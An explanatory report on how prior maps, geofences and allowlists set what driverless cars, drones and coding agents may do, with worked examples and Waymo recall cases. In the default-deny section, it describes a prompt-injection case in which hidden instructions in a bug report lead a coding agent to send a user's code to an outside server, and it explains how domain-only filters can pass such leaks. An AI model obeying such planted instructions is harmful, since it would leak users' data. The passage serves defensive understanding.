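# Prior world maps that define what an autonomous agent is allowed to do

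## What does it mean for a map to grant permission?

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that chooses its actions without a person directing each one. Many such systems determine which actions they may take by using a prior map, which is a description of their surroundings that someone made before the system began to act. In this broad sense, a road map with lanes and speed limits, a database of closed airspace, and a list of internet addresses are all prior maps. A mismatch is a difference between the prior map and the world that changes which actions are acceptable.

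A driverless car that could turn into either of two lanes can use its road map to check which it is allowed to enter. The map divides the road into short stretches of lane and attaches tags to each. In Lanelet2, an open-source map format common in research vehicles, the tags determine which vehicles may use a stretch. A stretch tagged "road" is open to all vehicles, according to FZI's *Tagging Lanelets and Areas*, while one tagged "bus_lane" is open only to buses, taxis and emergency vehicles. To check a stretch, the car's software calls canPass, a function documented in ROS's *Class TrafficRules*, which returns yes or no.

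A drone near an airport runs a similar check, comparing its satellite position with a geofence, a boundary, stored as coordinates, that the drone may not cross. *Airport GEO Zones*, from DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, describes rectangular "Restricted Zones" around runways that are 1.2 km wide and run 3 km past each end of the runway. A drone will not take off inside one, and if it flies up to the boundary from outside, it slows down and hovers.

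A coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run software, may need to download a package. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains when the company's agent Codex can do this. Internet access is off by default, and a user who turns it on can limit it to an allowlist, a list of permitted addresses. The ready-made list includes pypi.org, a public store of Python packages, so requests to that address go through, while requests to addresses not on the list fail.

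### Information and permission

In all these cases, a record made earlier determines what the agent is allowed to do. For example, canPass returns false for a bus lane even if the car's cameras show it is empty.

A map can instead serve as information that sensors can overrule. Waymo's *Building maps for self driving car* (2016) describes software that locates the car to within 10 cm by matching what its sensors detect against a stored map. When the road has changed, the live data take precedence over the map. Waymo (2020) described a system that detects such changes by cross-referencing sensor data with the onboard map, then reroutes the car.

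A map that gives information differs from one that grants permission in what the machine does when the map and the sensors disagree. In driving, one map often does both. The research vehicle in *One Stack to Rule them All* (2024) uses its Lanelet map as information when it chooses a route. The same map also sets the edges of the "driving area", and the planner computes possible paths only between those edges, even if the tarmac beyond them is clear.

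DJI's zones in the United States changed from restricting flights to warning pilots. DJI (2025) announced in January 2025 that its former no-fly zones there would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on official Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) data. The app now warns pilots and lets them decide whether to fly. DJI also maintained that its zones had always been an educational tool and never an enforcement tool. That is hard to reconcile with software that kept drones on the ground, which used the map as permission whatever DJI intended. *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas*, a help page from the flight-planning software maker DroneDeploy, told users that DroneDeploy's own app restricted no location but that DJI's software would still block take-off in a restricted one.

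### Two sets and two errors

Let s stand for a situation: everything that is true of the world at one moment, including the task in hand. In that situation the map M permits a set of actions, P(s). The actions that are acceptable in fact form another set, W(s). The two can differ in two directions:

- Wrong permissions are the members of P(s) outside W(s), written P(s) \ W(s). The map allows the action, and the real situation makes it unacceptable.
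- Wrong refusals are the members of W(s) outside P(s), written W(s) \ P(s). The map forbids the action, and the real situation makes it acceptable.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a hospital with ten corridors. Its map lists corridors 1 to 7 as open and 8 to 10 as closed for building work. A burst pipe has flooded corridor 3, and staff have parked occupied beds along corridor 6. The builders finished corridor 8 last night, but nobody has updated the map. So P(s) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7} and W(s) = {1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8}.

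| | Acceptable in fact | Unacceptable in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Map permits | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 | 3, 6 (wrong permissions) |
| Map forbids | 8 (wrong refusal) | 9, 10 |

The hospital could cut the map down to corridors 1 and 2. That removes both wrong permissions and leaves four wrong refusals (4, 5, 7 and 8). Opening all ten corridors removes the wrong refusal and creates four wrong permissions (3, 6, 9 and 10). Which map is best depends on what the errors cost. If a wrong permission costs 10 and a wrong refusal 1, the original map scores 2 × 10 + 1 = 21, the narrow one 4 and the wide one 40. If the robot carries urgent medicine and the costs are the other way round, the scores are 12, 40 and 4. (This treats all corridors alike. A robot that never needs corridor 6 loses nothing by the error there.)

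Even a better mapmaker could not avoid both errors with one fixed list unless the acceptable actions never change. To avoid wrong refusals, a fixed P must contain every action that is acceptable in at least one situation, which is the union of all the sets W(s). To avoid wrong permissions, it can contain only actions that are acceptable in every situation, which is their intersection. P can meet both requirements only if the union and intersection are equal, which requires W(s) to be the same in every situation.

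A software agent's permissions need to change with its task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in a code repository. The user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository. A single permission set that covered all these tasks would give the agent more access than it needs for any one of them. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of the "skills" (packaged instructions and code) that agents load, likewise notes that the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another.

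Wrong refusals can be serious, though they get less attention than wrong permissions. Before the 2025 change, a pilot with instant FAA approval to fly near an airport could still have to apply to DJI and wait for a manual review and an unlocking licence. DJI said this delayed public safety agencies doing lifesaving work, among others. In its answers to customers' questions, the company had already concluded that "unconditionally restricting device functionality based on geography alone is the wrong approach", because almost every place considered for a permanent geofence had some authorised operator who needed to get in. The same system can also make both errors. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which leading AI models had to work out the permissions for a task before it started. The models withheld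 some access that the task needed and granted some that it did not.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) uses a similar notation for groups of AI agents on shared infrastructure. There P is the set of actions that the platform permits, D is the part of P that an agent's instructions assign to it, and a violation is an action in P \ D that changes something. D differs from W because it lies wholly inside P, so wrong refusals cannot arise, and because an assigned action may still do harm. D has the practical advantage of being written down. A machine has no such record of W(s), which stands for a judgement about law, safety and what the owner would want, and people can dispute that judgement even after the event.

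Sensors help much more when a map wrongly permits an action than when it wrongly forbids one. A car that detects a fallen tree in a permitted lane can stop, so live data routinely remove actions from P(s). But if a planner computes paths only inside the mapped driving area, detecting an open road outside that area adds no actions to P(s).

### Five kinds of mismatch

The most familiar kind of error occurs when the world changes after it has been mapped. Waymo said that there is always construction going on somewhere in San Francisco and Los Angeles. All three of the hospital robot's errors were of this kind.

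Other maps are wrong from the start. The mapping guide for Autoware, an open-source driving system, tells mapmakers never to tag an ordinary road lane one_way=no. Autoware's *Category lane* warns that with this tag, the traffic rules let a vehicle drive the lane in both directions, so one wrong word permits driving against traffic. The fault in DJI's older airport zones was milder. They followed an international standard that did not always agree with the FAA's data. A search for recent changes would find neither error.

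A map can also be accurate but omit something that matters. DJI's zones are two-dimensional and assume a drone is at or below 400 feet above the ground. The classification may differ at higher altitudes. Road maps have a similar gap where digital signs set the speed limit. Lanelet2 can flag this gap with a function called hasDynamicRules, which reports that changeable rules apply to a stretch of road. The ROS documentation warns that the other functions' results are then unreliable, and leaves it to the developer to handle the changeable rules.

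Even a correct map can give a machine the wrong permissions if the machine is mistaken about where it is. If s is its actual situation and ŝ is the situation as the machine represents it, the machine looks up P(ŝ) instead of P(s). A DJI drone without a satellite signal can fly into a Restricted Zone, and it lands once the signal returns. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which a temporary positioning error makes a self-parking car appear to have left its permitted area. The car may continue as soon as it confirms that it is inside. A software agent can likewise be mistaken about which system it is acting on. A command that deletes test records may be on the allowlist for good reason, but it may do great damage if the agent is connected to the live database.

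Finally, a name can stay the same while its effect changes. OpenAI's ready-made list contains pypi.org, npmjs.org and github.com. These addresses are fixed, but people upload new material to them all the time. An agent that installs the latest version of a package gets whatever its owner last published. This kind of change is harder to detect than a closed road, which looks different from the road on the map, because the name still matches the list exactly.

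### Why designers decide in advance

Speed is one reason to set permissions in a map beforehand instead of having the machine judge each action as it comes up. An autonomous car's sensors deliver between 10 and 40 frames a second, according to *Semantic 3D Grid Maps for Autonomous Driving* (2022), which leaves 25 to 100 milliseconds to process each. Lane boundaries and speed limits worked out beforehand take little of that time. The paper also gives robustness as a reason to prepare map information offline. Waymo added that knowing a road's permanent features lets sensors and software focus on moving objects.

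Another reason is that people can review a permission before anyone relies on it. Road vehicles have a formal version of this, the operational design domain (ODD), which sets out the places and conditions in which an automated vehicle is approved to operate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an ODD as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road or traffic features. An ODD might consist of forty named streets, in daylight, without snow. The manufacturer sets the boundaries and describes them in its application, and an authority assesses the system before approving it. The approval turns a statement about design into a permission. On the road, the system must recognise the boundaries of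 its ODD, anticipate leaving it, and bring the vehicle to a safe stop when it reaches a boundary. Outside the ODD, P(s) contains little more than stopping safely.

Only part of an ODD is a prior map. The streets are stored in advance as coordinates, but the vehicle has to sense rain, fog and failing light itself. The United Nations' draft global regulation also combines the two. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft requires manufacturers to state geographic limits and road types along with weather, lighting and traffic conditions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026.

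A fixed permission also gives the same answer every time, so testers can tell what caused a result. *AgentCap* (2026), for example, describes a system that authorises the tool calls of AI agents. The researchers wrote each policy from descriptions of the tools and of the users' tasks, froze it before the test runs, and applied it unchanged to ordinary tasks and to every attack.

A formal proof also needs a fixed object. *MakSafe* (2026) is a framework for checking driving against road safety rules. It represents each lane by its road number, start coordinate, end coordinate, position across the road and direction of travel. The set of lanes L and the set of links between them E form a graph G = (L, E), which software can use to work out which lanes a vehicle can reach. A proof over G holds for every road that G describes correctly. If a lane in G has since closed, the proof is still valid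 for G but no longer applies to the street.

Some of the reasons are practical. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) says that companies gave permissions to roles instead of tasks because nobody could reissue a person's access for every piece of work. It argues that AI agents remove this obstacle, since their tasks arrive as text that software can read. Kanchi disagrees and argues that task-level permissions are unachievable at scale. An alternative is to ask the user each time, but one vendor cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the requests. This suggests that asking seldom stops anything, though it doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been fine.

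### What default deny protects against

Under default deny, a system refuses anything its list does not permit. Codex with its internet access off is the extreme case, because its list is empty. DJI's geofence instead stored the closed areas and allowed flight everywhere else, so drones could fly over any prison missing from the database.

Real maps mix default deny and default allow, sometimes within one format. According to ROS's *Tagging Linestrings*, if Lanelet2 cannot determine the type of a lane marking, it assumes that lane changes are not possible there, which is default deny. If a lane's type tag is missing, it assumes an ordinary lane open to vehicles, which is default allow. Presumably for this reason, FZI advises mapmakers to make sure that the software can infer the right users for every stretch.

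Default deny guarantees that an action missing from the list is never in P(s), for any s. This is very useful against surprises. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report with hidden instructions that lead the agent to send a user's latest code to an outside server, httpbin.org. The ready-made allowlist does not contain that address, so the request would fail even if the agent followed the instructions. GitHub also limits its own coding agent with a firewall and a recommended allowlist to reduce the risk of leaks.

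The guarantee does not cover the actions on the list. A permitted corridor stays permitted even when it floods. Docker, whose software runs agents in a sandbox with filtered network access, warns that its filter checks which domain a program contacts but does not inspect the traffic. Allowing github.com therefore allows everything on it, including pages that strangers control, through which an agent could leak data. If the hidden instructions in OpenAI's example had told the agent to send the code to a page on github.com, a filter that checked only domains would have allowed it.

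Under default deny, any omission from the list can also cause a wrong refusal. OpenAI concedes that finding the right domains may take some trial and error. Users notice a wrong refusal quickly because the task fails, and they add the missing address. They have no similar prompt to remove a wrong permission until something goes wrong, so an allowlist that people correct only in response to failures will tend to grow.

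## How does a detailed road map decide where a driverless car may go?

Unlike an allowlist, which can be just a list of names, a driverless car's map must also record shapes, because the car's permission to drive in a lane ends at the lane's edge. Developers call this a high-definition (HD) map. It is accurate to centimetres and records lanes, edges, signals and the rules attached to them.

Detailed road maps take a lot of work to make. Waymo staff manually drive every street in cars with lidar (a laser scanner). The company turns the scans into a map of lane lines, signals and speed limits, and tests it before sending it to the fleet. Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring HD Mapping that Scales*, explain why driverless-vehicle companies such as their employer, Nuro, took on this work. Early on, engineers could hardly imagine software that would reliably detect all these features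 while driving. They also worried that roads would change too often for a stored map to be much use, but away from building sites, many features turned out to stay the same for months or years.

### What the map contains

Lanelet2, the open format with the bus-lane tag, is the default in most research datasets on planning and prediction, according to *Generation of Training Data from HD Maps in the Lanelet2 Framework* (2024). *High-Definition Map Generation Technologies For Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes the three layers of a Lanelet2 map. The physical layer holds things a sensor could detect, such as lane markings, kerbs and traffic lights. The relational layer groups these into lanes and attaches traffic rules to them, and the topological layer holds the connections between lanes.

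The basic unit is the lanelet, a stretch of lane with exactly one line on its left and one on its right. Under the definition in Lanelet2's *Lanelet Primitives*, the traffic rules stay the same along its whole length, so where a dashed line turns solid, one lanelet ends and another begins. TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops the Autoware driving system, gives a sample record with these entries:

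| Entry | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| id | 34408 | this lanelet's own number |
| left | 34406 | the line that forms its left edge |
| right | 34407 | the line that forms its right edge |
| type | lanelet | the kind of record |
| subtype | road | an ordinary road lane |
| speed_limit | 30m/h | presumably 30 miles per hour |

The coordinates are stored in the points that make up lines 34406 and 34407, not in the record itself. The record also has no "permitted" entry, so the software uses the tags and the kind of vehicle to determine whether access is allowed. If a lanelet's tags forbid cars and allow buses, for example, the rules in Lanelet2's documentation mean that canPass returns true for a vehicle registered as a bus. It returns false for one registered only as a "vehicle", because the designers chose the cautious answer for unclear cases.

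A rule that involves other objects gets a separate record, called a regulatory element. Lanelet2's *Tagging Regulatory Elements* explains that the record for a traffic light points to the light and can also point to the stop line. The lanelets the light governs refer to that record.

Software derives the connections between lanes from the mapmaker's drawing. According to Autoware's *Lane*, two lanelets connect if the edges of the first end at the same points where the edges of the second begin, and neighbouring lanes must share a single line. Small drawing errors can therefore change what the car may do. *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving* (2022) criticises Lanelet2's rules for lacking information about driving against a lane's direction, which a car needs for overtaking. Autoware gets around this by finding the opposite lane through the shared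 centre line. If a mapmaker draws two centre lines, one for each direction, the software cannot find the opposite lane, and the car may be unable to pass a parked van.

The car also needs landmarks to find its position. Autoware keeps these in a point-cloud map, a three-dimensional scan of the surroundings. Mapmakers have to line up the lanelets with the scan, sideways and in height.

### One trip, step by step

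At the start of a trip, the car finds its position by matching live sensor data against the map. Waymo doesn't rely on GPS alone for this, because GPS can lose its signal. When the data and the map disagree, this kind of matching normally adjusts the car's estimated position, not the map. That makes the alignment of the lanelets important, because an Autoware car by default follows the midpoints between a lanelet's edges. If someone drew the lanelets half a metre too far left, the car could find its position in the scan perfectly and still drive half a metre off centre.

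To plan a route, Lanelet2 uses the map to build a graph of the lanelets that traffic rules allow one type of road user to use, then chooses the best path by a measure such as length or travel time. Autoware's *Mission Planner* computes a route from the static map alone, without considering roadworks that block lanes, and keeps that route until it receives a new destination or new checkpoints.

The planner then turns the route into a path and a speed. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, one part of the planner marks out a drivable area, and another computes the final trajectory inside it. The area's left edge comes from the leftmost lanelet and its right edge from the rightmost, according to Autoware's notes on the drivable area. In the research vehicle of *One Stack to Rule them All*, the area can include the next lane if the traffic rules allow a lane change. The map again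 takes priority over the sensors. If an Autoware car cannot stay inside the area, a setting makes it stop before it leaves.

A driverless car relies on its map for the positions of a traffic light and its stop line, and on its cameras for the light's colour. If nobody has added a new light to the map, the traffic-light module has no record of it to act on, however clearly the cameras show it.

Live perception detects what the map cannot contain, such as pedestrians and other vehicles. Sensor data takes precedence over the map for obstacles, and the car slows, stops or steers around them within the drivable area. An earlier edition of Autoware's *Planning component design* also lists automatic emergency braking as a last layer of safety that should work even if positioning or perception fails.

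There has been at least one exception, in which the software used the map to overrule the sensors about whether an obstacle existed. In an older version of the software, Autoware.Auto's *off_map_obstacles_filter_nodes* discarded detected objects that lay off the map, because false detections there kept interrupting parking. The developers called this a temporary workaround.

Newer, learned planners may still depend on the map. Autoware 2.0 lets users replace the rule-based planner with one based on machine learning, but the route still comes from the map and a separate validator still checks the result. Nuro tried a looser arrangement, in which a single model learns how much weight to give an old map and how much to give live sensor data. Bateman and colleagues trained it on artificial map errors and tested it on real changes from the company's backlog of outdated maps. The model handled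 small changes well, such as a shifted kerb, but struggled to reject the old map after large ones, such as a rebuilt intersection. The researchers suspect that the map is right so often that the model can treat even good sensor data as less reliable.

Waymo's public descriptions are less specific than Autoware's. Waymo tells riders that the map sets the route before the trip starts, but doesn't give the rule for leaving that route when the sensors detect a blockage.

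### A graph of six segments

The following made-up network has one start and one destination.

| Segment | Length | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 100 m | B or C |
| B | 200 m | D or E |
| C | 300 m | E |
| D | 200 m | F |
| E | 250 m | F |
| F (destination) | 100 m | |

There are three routes from A to F: A-B-D-F at 600 m, A-B-E-F at 650 m and A-C-E-F at 750 m. A router that minimises length picks A-B-D-F.

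If the operator removes D from the map, the router returns A-B-E-F, which is 50 m longer. If the operator also removes E, no path is left and Lanelet2's search returns nothing. The operator can also exclude a lane without deleting it, either by changing its tags so that canPass returns false or by giving the links into it an infinite cost, which makes Lanelet2 leave those links out of the graph.

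Suppose instead that D is still on the map but a work crew has closed the actual road. The router still picks A-B-D-F, canPass still returns true for D, and the drivable area still runs through it. Entering D belongs to P(s) but not to W(s), so it is a wrong permission. The car drives along A and B normally.

If the crew has put a barrier across the lane at the entrance to D, the car detects an obstacle and stops. If there is only a sign beside open tarmac, the car has to recognise the sign and work out that it applies to the lane. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reported that Waymo's cars failed to do this in Phoenix in April 2026, when they drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones.

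Even after the car stops successfully, the map still permits it to use D. From the end of B, the mapped distance to the end of F is 300 m through D and 350 m through E, so a router that searches the same graph will choose D again. Sending the car through E requires changing the graph or adding a checkpoint on E. Waymo has automated part of this process. A Waymo car that detects a changed road also shares the information with the rest of the fleet, so other cars can avoid the same mistake.

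Rerouting also takes time. Autoware lets a car change route while driving autonomously only if the car is far enough from the point where the new route begins. If the threshold were 10 seconds, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would have to detect the closure by the halfway point of B, 100 m before the fork.

### Editing the approved area

An operator can take a road out of service by marking it as outside the operational design domain (ODD), the places and conditions in which the car is approved to drive. In Autoware, the operator does this with one tag, no_drivable_lane=yes. Autoware's *No Drivable Lane* gives possible reasons for using it, including roadworks, a slope the vehicle cannot handle, and business requirements. The car stops before a tagged lane and is then meant to ask a human driver to take over, although the documentation lists the function for that request as not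 yet implemented. A separate setting determines whether the router considers the tag. If that setting is off, the router could still send a car towards the tagged lane, where it would stop.

A small map edit can unintentionally close a road to most traffic. For example, someone might add the tag participant:vehicle:taxi=yes to an ordinary road lanelet just to confirm that taxis may use it. Under the override rule that FZI documents, Lanelet2 would then ignore the subtype and close the lanelet to everyone except taxis.

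Waymo's approval in California shows that a map can largely define an operational design domain (ODD). Waymo set out the approved area in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which it sent to the state's Public Utilities Commission that January. The approval covers all road types, speed limits and hours, and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road. The main remaining limit is the boundary of a shaded area on two maps. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles expanded the approved area in November 2025 to include San Diego and Sacramento, among other places.

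Waymo sets a second boundary of its own within that one. The letter states that the company may adjust the geographic area for some or all of its cars at any time. Waymo used this kind of control in May 2026, when it stopped driving on freeways in several US markets while it updated its software, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Its cars stayed in service on surface streets.

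Driver-assistance systems that work only on mapped highways use the same method. In *Reliable and safe HD maps for automated driving*, Kuhn (2023), of the car software company Elektrobit, says map data can record which roads the manufacturer has cleared for automated driving. It can also be used to ask the driver to take over in good time before the cleared stretch ends. A driver who needs 10 seconds to take over at 130 km/h covers about 360 m in that time. The end of a cleared stretch may have nothing at the roadside for a camera to detect, but the map can locate it at any distance ahead. However, the NDS Association, an industry body for map standards, warns that the infotainment maps in today's cars are unsuitable for safety-critical systems.

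### What sensors can check

Kuhn was describing work on a draft of ISO/TS 5083, an international specification for the safety of automated driving. The draft's chapter on HD maps defines "reliable map attributes" as those that significantly affect safety or availability, and separates detectable attributes from non-detectable ones.

If the map places a lane line 40 cm from where the car's cameras detect it, the software can register the conflict. But a manufacturer's clearance for automated driving exists only as a record, so no sensor reading could contradict it. A car that missed the update withdrawing the clearance would keep driving itself without any sign of trouble.

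Sensors can detect many road attributes only in part. A camera can distinguish a solid white line from a solid yellow one, but what each means depends on the country. In Japan, drivers may change lanes across a solid white line but not a solid yellow one, according to Autoware's mapping guide. Lanelet2 prohibits lane changes across any solid line by default, so a Japanese map needs an extra tag on each solid white line to allow them.

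San Francisco has Safety Zones where passengers board buses and streetcars. When a bus has stopped near one, a car may not pass it at more than 10 mph unless otherwise posted. Sensors can detect the bus but not the speed limit, so Waymo stores the zones in its map.

Lanelet2 can record that a road closes at weekends, but according to its documentation, it ignores such changeable rules by default. The road therefore counts as open on Saturday, and if there is no barrier or sign, the car's sensors will not reveal the error either.

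Kuhn lists snow, ice and fog among the reasons to store information that sensors can normally collect. When snow covers a lane line, the car depends on the map for the line's position and cannot check whether the map is right.

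## What happened when Waymo's cars met closed, flooded and mis-mapped roads?

Some of the most detailed public accounts of driverless cars acting on wrong permissions come from recall filings. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo owns all the cars affected by its recalls and installs the corrected software or map itself, so none of them go back to a dealer. In its filings, Waymo gives the share of cars with the defect as 100%, presumably because they all run the same software.

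### A utility pole in Phoenix

On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo explained that such a collision could occur when four conditions coincided:

- The pole stood inside the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
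- The car's perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
- The pole lay in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The pole had a score, so the car had apparently detected it. Sensors normally take precedence over the map for obstacles, but the software rated the pole as nearly harmless, and the map allowed the car to drive where the pole stood. According to Waymo, correcting either fault should have been enough to prevent the crash. The company corrected both, giving all 672 affected cars new software by June 3 and a new map by June 6.

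The filing lists both the map and the software as recalled components. Waymo said the map work ensured that the map met its own specifications near poles, which implies that the old map did not. If the pole was already there when Waymo mapped the alley, the map was wrong from the start. Waymo produced map updates over two weeks, so it probably added edges in many places besides this alley, though it gave no number.

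### Flood water in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the event in San Antonio during extreme weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo described the defect as a possibility that its cars will slow for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping. The company did not explain why the speed of the road matters. Stopping in fast traffic is also risky, so the software may have balanced that risk against the risk of the water, but this is a guess.

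The road had changed since Waymo mapped it, which is the most familiar kind of mismatch, and the car's sensors had already detected the change. The main problem was that the software still allowed the car to use the lane despite that detection.

That same day, as a first remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' "approved scope of operation", in effect the operational design domain (ODD), to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded high-speed road. It did this with weather-related controls and map changes, and all 3,791 affected cars had the new limits by the end of the day. In its letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA listed the permanent remedy as still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report.

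Closing roads in advance works even if the cars never get better at judging water, but it also closes roads that turn out to be dry. Suppose the controls close a low-lying road for 20 hours in a month, and water covers it for 2 of them. The closure removes 2 hours of wrong permission and adds 18 hours of wrong refusal. If an hour of wrong permission costs 10 times as much as an hour of wrong refusal, the closure saves 20 and costs 18, so it is barely worth having. A sharper forecast that closed the road for only 5 hours, including the 2 wet ones, would save the same 20 and cost 3. (All these figures are invented.)

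### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

Freeway roadworks have caused Waymo more trouble than poles or floods. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars had entered work zones 13 times. It reported another 11 entries into closed lanes in a November recall, according to Rivers's account of the recall documents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

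| Date in 2026 | Entries | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | 1 | drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| April 19 | 5 | drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix |
| May 18 | 7 | drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 9 | 3 | entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed |

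The true total may be higher, because when Waymo explained why it restricted freeway driving in May, it referred to the seven Bay Area entries "and other events" without describing all of them.

In Phoenix, Waymo said that its cars "did not recognize" the closure signs, and that road crews had planned the work in advance. It did not mention an outdated map, but the cars' routing data probably still showed the ramps as open. If the data had marked a ramp as closed, the router would have chosen another way onto the freeway, as it does when an operator deletes a segment from the map. Perhaps Waymo never received the closure notices, or perhaps it had the wrong hours or the wrong ramp. In any of these cases, the map still allowed the cars to use ramps that had since closed, and their cameras failed to correct the error.

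Part of the remedy supports this inference. In the original recall filing at NHTSA, dated June 17, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The amended version of July 2 describes operational changes that better identify planned construction zones and reduce the chance of entering them. Waymo would have had little reason to improve its advance knowledge of closures if that knowledge had been complete. But the filing does not specify whether the information goes into the cars' map, into a separate list of closed roads or to the staff who manage the fleet.

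The Bay Area entries are harder to classify. The cars were already on the freeway and crossed between cones into an adjacent closed lane. Waymo wrote that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the work zone. If the software did not recognise the zone, these entries resemble the ones in Phoenix, and a map with up-to-date lane closures might have prevented them. If it recognised the zone but entered to avoid another hazard, the case is closer to the flood, and an up-to-date map would have helped only if the software had given the closure more weight.

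Lane closures are also harder to map than ramp closures. A planned ramp closure affects a single link in the map, and a transport agency can announce it days ahead. For a lane closure, the map must record which lane has closed and where the cones begin and end, and a crew can move the cones during the night. Even with very good advance notice, the car would still need its cameras to detect some of these details.

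Waymo's earlier measures don't seem to have helped keep its cars out of closed lanes. After the Phoenix entries, it restricted freeway driving until it had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures. The seven Bay Area entries came about a month later, though it isn't clear whether the April restrictions applied there.

The June recall covered 3,871 cars. According to the amended filing, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may already be inside one, which implies that some cars will still enter them. Waymo also made more remote assistance available so that staff can help cars that enter a zone. Freeway service began to resume on June 25, and the last cars received the software by June 29. It is unclear from the filing whether only updated cars went back on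 freeways in those four days.

### California's freeway ban

The problem recurred on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that holds back the vehicles behind it. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

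California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's freeway driving from November 11. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. It noted that the new incidents came after the May entries had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. The order covers Waymo's permits to carry the public and to test driverless cars, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

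The order changes the approved area, not the software. Like the hospital robot whose map shrank to two corridors, a car barred from freeways can never enter a closed freeway lane. But it also cannot use any open freeway, so the ban replaces a small number of wrong permissions with a very large number of wrong refusals. The DMV evidently judged this trade-off acceptable while road workers were at risk.

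Potter reports that before it lifts the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A perfect feed of planned closures would not meet that requirement by itself. The requirement seems reasonable, since a traffic break or an emergency lane closure may happen without notice.

The incident on US 101 also suggests a limit to Waymo's practice of sharing detected road changes across its fleet. If the first car's software treats a coned-off lane as open, the car reports no change, and the next car arrives with the same map and software. This may be why several cars made the same mistake on one day, though Waymo has not said so.

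### The two November recalls

On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, one of which (26E086) covers closed freeway lanes. According to that filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The wording suggests the update was meant to keep cars away from closures rather than make them better at recognising cones. Three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on November 9.

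The three cars on US 101 fall within the dates of the first eight entries, so they are probably included in those eight. The three on November 9 are probably additional. Waymo had no permanent remedy when it filed the recall, and its cars are staying off freeways for now. Wilkins attributes the description of the cause, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]", to the DMV, but the quotation links to the federal filing, so the wording is probably Waymo's. It again describes recognition and response and does not mention the map.

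Press reports disagree about how many cars the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall, and Wilkins gives over 4,400 for the closed-lane recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a summary of other coverage, cites one report that gives 3,871. That is the number in the June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving, while the November recalls cover the fifth and sixth generations. The higher figure is therefore more likely to be right, and someone probably copied the lower one from June.

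The other November recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Presumably the car went back to the intersection's ordinary rules when it could no longer detect the officer. Waymo completed the software update on November 6, before filing the recall.

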